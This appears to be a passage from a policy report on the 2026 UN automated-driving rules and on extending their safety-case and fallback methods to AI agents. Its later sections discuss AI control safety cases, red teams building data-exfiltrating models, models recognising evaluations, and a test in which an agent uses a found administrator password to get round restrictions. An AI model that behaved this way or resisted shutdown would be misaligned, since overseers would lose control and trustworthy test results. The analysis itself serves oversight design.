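### The case against it

The verb "supplement" also points to the main criticism. The 2026 rules rely much more on the documents. If a regulation sets no numerical threshold for driving performance, two competent assessors can read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, and a third could not show that either was wrong. Under mutual recognition, an approval based on the more lenient conclusion is valid everywhere the regulation applies. When Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competencies of authorities also covered those that only receive an approval from another country, the British delegate said it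 covered only those that grant approvals.

Regulators rely on the manufacturer for more than evidence. The manufacturer describes the ODD, picks the human comparison, chooses most of the scenarios and builds the simulator. In some places its own documents also set the standard it has to meet. Under a July 2026 change to the guidance, a fallback counts as failed if the system doesn't reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer defined in the safety case. The same change removed provisions about where the car stops. A fallback is therefore less likely to count as failed if the manufacturer defines the response loosely.

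The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, raised a related objection to a draft of the EU rules. It warmly welcomed the requirement that an automated vehicle anticipate what other road users will do, but complained that the draft didn't explicitly assess the vehicle's ability to do this. ETSC also considered an audit insufficient for showing that a car obeys foreign traffic law. It wanted tests on the roads of each country covered by the approval, and physical checks that a car detects when it crosses a border. These would be expensive for a company that sells in thirty countries, but good documentation doesn't prevent a car from misreading a foreign road sign.

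Regulation No. 157 also depended on the manufacturer's hazard analysis, and its numbers covered only the dangers its drafters knew how to calculate. But where a calculation exists, giving it up seems a mistake. The 2026 rules could keep the safety case as the general method and add minimum requirements for common situations, so that no argument could excuse a taxi that failed to stop for a pedestrian in plain view on a dry road. The safety case would then have to cover only what the minimums left out. The drawback is that some companies would probably treat the minimums as targets, but without any minimum, an assessor has weaker grounds to challenge a manufacturer's claim that its system is good enough.

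The motoring and motorsport federation FIA supports the rules, but its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

### Defects and the next revision

The drafters agree that the texts need more work. In October 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a list of technical and drafting issues that it wanted clarified or corrected. The most serious kind is a mismatch between requirements and assessments, which a British paper from the week before describes in Regulation No. 185. Some requirements in sections 6 and 7 have no specific assessment in section 8, some assessments have no corresponding requirement, and in other cases the two don't match directly. The paper lists the options of aligning section 8, simplifying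 it, merging it into the other sections, removing it or leaving it alone.

If a requirement has no matching assessment, the manufacturer must still meet it, but the authority has no agreed way to check whether it has. The authority can also find a fault through an assessment that has no matching requirement, and then it has no legal ground to refuse approval. This mismatch between requirements and assessments probably dates from when FRAV wrote what systems must do and VMAD wrote how to check them. The list of future work still includes items left over from merging the two groups' texts.

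Other British papers deal with subjects that the first versions left open. One divides remote support for driverless cars into four categories:

- remote termination, which disables the automated features until somebody lifts the order;
- remote fleet management, which involves observing the car without driving it;
- remote assistance, in which a person provides information while the ADS keeps driving;
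- remote driving, in which the person performs the driving task.

The last distinction matters most. Someone who tells a stuck automated taxi that a lane is open provides information, while someone who steers it around the obstruction is its driver. The United Kingdom wants to settle the definitions before considering new requirements.

Another paper, written with the British approval authority, considers approving an ADS as a separate unit, as tyres and lamps are. A software company could then have its system assessed once and sell it to several carmakers. But a driving system depends on the car's brakes and on where its sensors are placed. The paper also warns that suppliers might withhold information or that it might be unclear who was legally responsible. It suggests shared safety management requirements, with validation in each vehicle.

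Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The experts answered that the draft already described animal behaviour in detail, but that description covers animals as hazards that a car must expect. Changing the definition could make animals road users that the system has to protect. Every duty that mentions other road users might then apply to a dog, and perhaps to a hedgehog. The experts' question about insects was reasonable, but a definition could be limited to animals above a certain size. It would also have to specify what the car should do when braking for a squirrel would endanger the motorcyclist behind. None of the headings in the group's plan for the next phase, as UNECE summarises it, mentions animals.

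A successor group, ADS2, will handle that next phase and holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. It has six co-chairs, decides by consensus and must keep its proposals performance-based and technology-neutral, so a return to detailed formulas looks unlikely. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the plan includes at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due at GRVA by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. Votes and the treaty's waiting period come after that. Some of the defects found in October could therefore remain in force for two or three years, and authorities will have to grant the first approvals under rules that still contain them.

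The older rule, Regulation No. 157, is moving towards the newer ones. In September 2026 GRVA adopted amendments to it on the safety management system and on using lane-keeping systems in several countries. The regulation keeps its formulas, so it may become the closest thing to the hybrid described above, though only on motorways.

### National versions

The GTR passed by consensus, with twelve parties in favour and three abstaining. Its practical effect depends on what governments do with it, and so far they are responding rather differently.

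In March 2026, before the vote, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles to bring them closer to the UN framework. EU authorities have worked with rules of this kind since 2022, which should give them a head start in judging safety cases.

Britain's law on authorising self-driving vehicles is not yet in force. In a lawyer's note, *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN texts to help make deployment possible through a uniform approach to safety, approval and data recording.

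The United States supported the GTR but is moving more slowly. NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was technically feasible, whether it conflicted with existing federal standards and how it would affect innovation. In its notice, the agency described governments as incorporating "parts or all" of a GTR, so the United States could adopt only part of this one. In July 2026 NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases, and comments are open until July 2027. American companies may therefore first encounter the UN method as voluntary guidance.

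China has written the most detailed rules. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which its delegate had described to GRVA in January, came out on 30 July, five weeks after the vote. It covers level 3 and level 4 systems in cars, vans, trucks and buses. According to UNECE's summary, a level 3 system whose user doesn't take over must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A level 4 system must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The UN texts, by contrast, leave the choice of stopping place largely to the manufacturer's safety case.

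A company that wants to sell the same car in Europe and China will have to satisfy both sets of rules. It will probably design for the Chinese stopping rules and cite the result in its European safety case, since a car that reaches the roadside whenever it can is easy to defend to any assessor. Detailed national standards could therefore supply some of the minimums that the UN text lacks, but they could also conflict. If China required a car to leave its lane in a situation where another country required it to stay in it, the manufacturer would need different software for each country, and the case for a single global text would be weaker.

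## Applying the method to other AI systems

Automated cars depend on machine learning, so the governments in Geneva had to consider whether to regulate the AI models inside a car or only what the car does. Their answer affects how far the same method could apply to AI systems that don't drive.

### The model or the vehicle?

In June 2018, WP.29's secretariat gave it a discussion paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence and vehicle regulations* (2018), which WP.29 passed to a task force on testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) records the main disagreement, which came out at GRVA in February 2021. Russia's expert argued that AI is software and therefore a design feature, and that vehicle regulations should set no design requirements for it. He also thought it impossible to verify the performance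 of AI systems, and suggested that an audit could deal with the risks. The expert from CLEPA, the parts suppliers' association, disputed that verification was impossible, citing statistical methods and black-box testing, which examines what a system does without looking inside it.

Russia's first point fits the usual practice, since a braking rule sets a deceleration and lets the manufacturer choose the brake pad material. But if the second point were also true, an authority could check little besides paperwork. CLEPA's answer was better, because an engineer can count how often a car stops for a dummy pedestrian without knowing how its neural network recognises one, although finding rare errors would take far more tests than any authority can run.

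The 2026 rules on automated driving systems (ADS) mostly regulate the vehicle's behaviour and the company behind it. NHTSA's list of what the draft global regulation covered included no requirements specific to AI models. The drafts did contain a statement on the use of AI. OICA and CLEPA filed a paper to clarify it in December 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A driving system has to meet the same driving duties whether it uses a neural network or hand-written code. The rules apply to the model indirectly, because a manufacturer can hardly argue that its tests are sufficient without explaining how it trained the model and on what data.

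GRVA came closest to regulating the model itself when it discussed learning after approval. In September 2022 OICA supported GRVA's view that a new version of AI software needs approval if it is relevant to the type approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence*. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, later advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning, in which a system keeps learning while people use it. A milder draft resolution, which WP.29 discussed in November 2023, would have allowed AI updates without renewed certification unless they significantly modified a certified function, according to UNECE. Any AI product that its maker updates raises the same question, because an approval means little once the tested system is no longer the one in use.

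### A risk framework for automotive AI

GRVA agreed in 2021 that AI had uses in vehicles beyond driving and driver assistance, and the British expert mentioned emissions as one area it could affect, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2025 the United Kingdom and Germany proposed a separate group under WP.29. According to UNECE, the two governments said that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, while approval authorities and technical services lacked a "frame of reference" for auditing how companies had developed the AI.

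The European Union supported the proposal but insisted that the group's guidance leave open whether governments would later need binding requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group's co-chairs come from the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to GRVA* (2026).

By April 2026 it had a catalogue of 23 risks, arranged by stage from specification to use on the road. One is distribution shift, in which the data in use differ from the training data, such as when a pedestrian detector trained in a warm city encounters people in heavy winter coats. Others include data poisoning and insufficient test coverage. For each risk, the catalogue lists relevant standards and frameworks, including ISO/PAS 8800 (on AI safety in road vehicles), the US government's AI risk framework and the EU AI Act.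 The United Kingdom proposed adding organisational risks, such as a lack of independence between the people who develop a model and those who verify it. UNECE also lists a version from OICA and CLEPA with only 14 risks.

The group combined this work in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, which adds "illustrative" ways of managing the risks. The group has since identified nine common practices in three blocks, which cover governance, engineering and the supporting argument. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it has not yet decided whether to add human oversight and controllability.

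Leaving out provisions for taking over and stopping might do little harm in a car, since other rules already cover them. A regulator who borrowed the framework for software that sends payments or runs commands would have to restore them and also set limits. For instance, the risk catalogue gives an auditor good questions about poisoned data but doesn't specify how much of it would justify refusing an approval.

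### How the EU AI Act treats cars

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies most of its product-safety duties only to "high-risk" AI systems, which can include AI safety components of vehicles. But Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older laws, including the EU's type-approval law for motor vehicles, from nearly all of these duties. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle law.

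A carmaker therefore doesn't need a second assessment under the AI Act. This is sensible, but it means the Act affects cars only as far as the Commission carries its requirements over into vehicle rules. Doing this through extra EU-only rules could undermine the common UN approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed aligning the WP.29 group's framework with compliance under the AI Act, which might reduce the need for extra rules. The Centre also wanted to delete some of the risk descriptions as redundant or too technical.

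High-risk systems outside such products, for example software that ranks job applicants, will face the duties directly from December 2027. Their providers must manage risks, check their training data, document the system, keep logs and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. These duties mostly cover how to build a system and what qualities it should have. No article specifies how a recruitment system must treat a gap in someone's employment, whereas Regulation No. 157 specifies what a car must do when another vehicle cuts in.

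The EU AI Act's closest equivalent to a vehicle fallback is in Article 14, on human oversight. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act sets no time limit for stopping and gives no general definition of a safe state. Regulation No. 157 is more specific about both, but only because its drafters knew they were regulating cars on motorways.

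The Act's logging duty is similarly general. A high-risk system must automatically record events that help to identify risks, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including when each use began and ended and who verified the result. These requirements resemble those for the car's log, and other high-risk systems could have a similar list.

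### Who writes the rules for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate duties under the Act. The Act classes the most capable of these models as posing "systemic risk", and their providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company assesses dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and sends a report to the EU's AI Office. In the report, the company must justify releasing the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

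It must also include the company's specification of how the model should behave. Several companies publish one. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the text in training, acknowledges that the models may fall short of it, and commits to reporting the differences in the system cards that accompany its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company combines general values with explicit rules and has a process for changing individual parts.

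| | Who specifies the behaviour | Who checks it before release | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type approval | Governments, with details left to the manufacturer | An approval authority | Changes of control, safety events and incidents |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly the provider, within general duties | Usually the provider; an outside body for some systems | Events relevant to risk, and serious incidents |
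| Code of practice, general-purpose models | The company | The company, normally with independent evaluators | A model report and serious incidents |
| Published behaviour documents | The company | The company | Whatever the company decides to publish |

The first column matters most. A company can correct a badly worded rule in its own document in an afternoon, while a UN amendment takes most of a year. But the company can just as quickly weaken a rule that its model keeps breaking. A manufacturer that wants to weaken a UN rule has to persuade governments first, even if it helped write the draft.

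### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* contains rules that look more like vehicle clauses. Microsoft published the 37-page draft in September 2026 and intends it to guide model development from 2027 onward (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bars Microsoft's models from resisting shutdown and from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and ranks human control above finishing the task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

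An assessor could test the shutdown rule fairly easily by sending the command at different points in a task, timing the response and checking whether the model did anything to delay shutdown. The rule about working around restrictions is testable if somebody has written the restrictions down. The ban on hidden reasoning is much harder to check, because an assessor would need to know the model's real reasoning to compare it with what the model displays.

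The code is a company document and has no legal force. No authority approves a model under it, and Microsoft can revise or abandon it at any time. But it gives legislators some wording to start from, much as industry papers did for the lane-keeping rule.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Researchers have also proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, group the possible arguments into four kinds:

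- inability: the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe;
- control: outside measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, would prevent one;
- trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but will behave as intended;
- deference: credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

An inability argument is probably the easiest to support, since a developer can show that the model fails at dangerous tasks even when experts try hard to make it succeed. But the argument stops holding as models improve. Carmakers can rarely use it, because every car can kill someone. In their safety cases they mostly argue that the system will drive well, which is closer to an argument from trustworthiness. They can support it with measurements of distance and speed, while nobody has comparable measurements of a model's intentions.

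In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) work through a control argument in which a hypothetical developer tries to show that an AI agent used inside the company won't smuggle out sensitive data. A red team, whose job is to attack, builds models that deliberately try to steal data in a copy of the working environment. The case depends on three claims: that the red team brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the results.

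The second claim has a close parallel in the vehicle rules, which require a manufacturer to show that its simulator matches reality. The first claim has almost no parallel there. An assessor may feed a car false sensor signals, but doesn't have to consider whether the car is trying to crash.

### An illustration: the fallback clause for a software agent

Under Regulation No. 157, a car warns the driver, keeps driving for at least 10 seconds unless there is a severe failure, and then stops by itself. The following invented clause shows how a regulator might rewrite this rule for a software agent. The agent moves a company's customer records to a new database at 500 records a minute while a human supervisor does other work.

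> If the agent lacks a permission it needs, or cannot establish that its next step is within the task, it shall immediately stop making changes and ask the supervisor. If the supervisor does not answer within 10 minutes, the agent shall restore the data to its last consistent state, give up its access and end the task. It shall not resume until a person restarts it.

| Element | Regulation No. 157 | Agent clause | Agreed measure? |
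|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event, a failure or an unavailable driver | A refused command, or a step that may be outside the task | For refused commands, yes. For the limits of a task, no |
| Deadline | The stop may begin 10 s after the demand | Changes stop at once; the task ends after 10 minutes | No |
| Default safe action | Brake to a standstill, aiming for no more than 4 m/s² | Restore the last consistent state and give up access | For many databases, yes. For tasks in general, no |
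| Log entry | Time and reason of the demand, and start of the stop | Time, refused command, request, all later commands and end of task | No |
| Test | The authority varies the conditions on a track | An assessor withdraws a permission at a random moment, in 300 runs | No agreed number of runs or pass mark |

The deadline changes most. A car has to keep moving while it waits for the driver, because stopping in traffic is dangerous. An agent that kept working for 10 minutes would move another 5,000 records, perhaps all to the wrong place, whereas pausing does almost no harm. The agent should therefore stop first and ask afterwards. The 10 minutes are a guess. Drivers' takeover times come from experiments, and similar experiments would have to measure how long a supervisor needs to understand what an agent has been doing.

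But pausing can cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through a payroll leaves half the staff unpaid, and one that balances the load on a power grid may have to keep going until someone takes over. So the default safe action has to depend on the task, just as the best place for a car to stop depends on the road.

The test also needs traps. An assessor could leave an administrator's password in a file the agent is likely to read. An agent that used the password to continue would fail the test even if it finished the job, which is roughly what Microsoft's rule against working around restrictions would require. Other runs should include a harmless warning that the agent should ignore, like the manhole lid in the car's track tests. The log should be on a machine the agent can't write to.

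If the agent passes all 300 runs, the assessor can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time, provided the runs resemble real use. At 1,000 such situations a day across all customers, that could still mean up to ten failures a day. Software is easier to test further because 30,000 runs need computing time rather than track time, and passing all of them would lower the bound to one failure in ten days.

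### Where driving is easier to regulate

The example was easy to write because the agent had a narrow job. Somebody may ask a general-purpose agent to book a flight and then repair a server, and no committee could list every task it might be given. The ADS rules handle a smaller version of this problem by requiring the manufacturer to describe the system's operational design domain (ODD). A company that deploys an agent could similarly declare which accounts it may use, which commands it may run and how much it may spend. Computers can enforce such limits more reliably than a car can detect fog. But the developer of the underlying model doesn't know every way customers will use it. The British paper on approving driving software separately from the car raises much the same problem. Approving each deployment would solve it but would require a great many approvals, so it probably makes sense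 only where an agent can do serious damage.

There is also no agreed human benchmark for other AI systems. The vehicle rules compare a system with a competent and careful driver, and even that comparison is disputed. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation, warns that simple comparisons of risk between automated and human-driven vehicles cause practical problems in certification. It recommends comparing like with like and checking whether risk moves from one group of people to another. For instance, an automated fleet could have fewer crashes overall but hit more cyclists.

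For many software tasks, nobody has good figures on how often careful people make serious mistakes. A careful person can still serve as a benchmark for specific conduct. Most database administrators would agree that a careful colleague doesn't use a password they happen to find, and an assessor could apply that standard without knowing any error rates. The benchmark works less well for things no person does, such as running ten thousand copies of oneself at once.

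Harm is also harder to measure, because manipulation or bad advice may leave no clear trace, whereas a collision has a time, a place and a speed. A regulator could begin with software harms that are easy to count, such as deleted records, mistaken payments and hours of lost service. The AI Act goes further by counting certain breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents that providers must report, although providers may well disagree about what qualifies. ITF also wants incident reports from automated vehicles to include the distance driven and the conditions. The equivalent for agents would be the number and type of tasks, since ten deleted databases in a thousand tasks is a much higher rate than ten in ten million.

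The most difficult objection is that a model may behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise the emissions test, but a language model may recognise a test without anyone intending it to. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time.

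Regulation No. 157 offers some protection through unannounced test conditions and drives on public roads. ITF also recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising test scenarios. Randomising helps against a developer who prepares for a known test, but it helps less against a model that notices something artificial in every version, such as a customer database full of invented names. The control argument avoids part of the problem by assuming that the model may be hostile and testing the safeguards instead, but it still needs a red team at least as capable as the model.

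ITF proposes formal procedures, like those in aviation, to ensure that everyone in the industry learns from each safety incident, and it thinks data on near misses may also be relevant. This approach would be useful for AI agents because it doesn't depend on a perfect test. A developer whose model had used a password it had found would have to tell its competitors as well as the regulator. Companies might resist, but they would learn of the problem before their own models did the same. ITF's work, which grew out of an expert meeting in January 2023, concerns vehicles, so extending it to agents is an inference from its argument.

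Most AI systems have no equivalent of the authorities that approve vehicles. The EU's AI Office receives reports on the most capable models but doesn't certify them before release. A new authority would need staff who could challenge developers, and the International Transport Forum notes that those skills are concentrated in the private sector. Even vehicle authorities, which had testing organisations and decades of practice to build on, lacked a way to audit AI development.

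Governments could begin with something closer to American self-certification. This might be enough for an agent that runs on the developer's servers, since a regulator could order changes for every user at once. It would work badly for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies. A check before release would matter more for those models than for cars, which authorities can recall.
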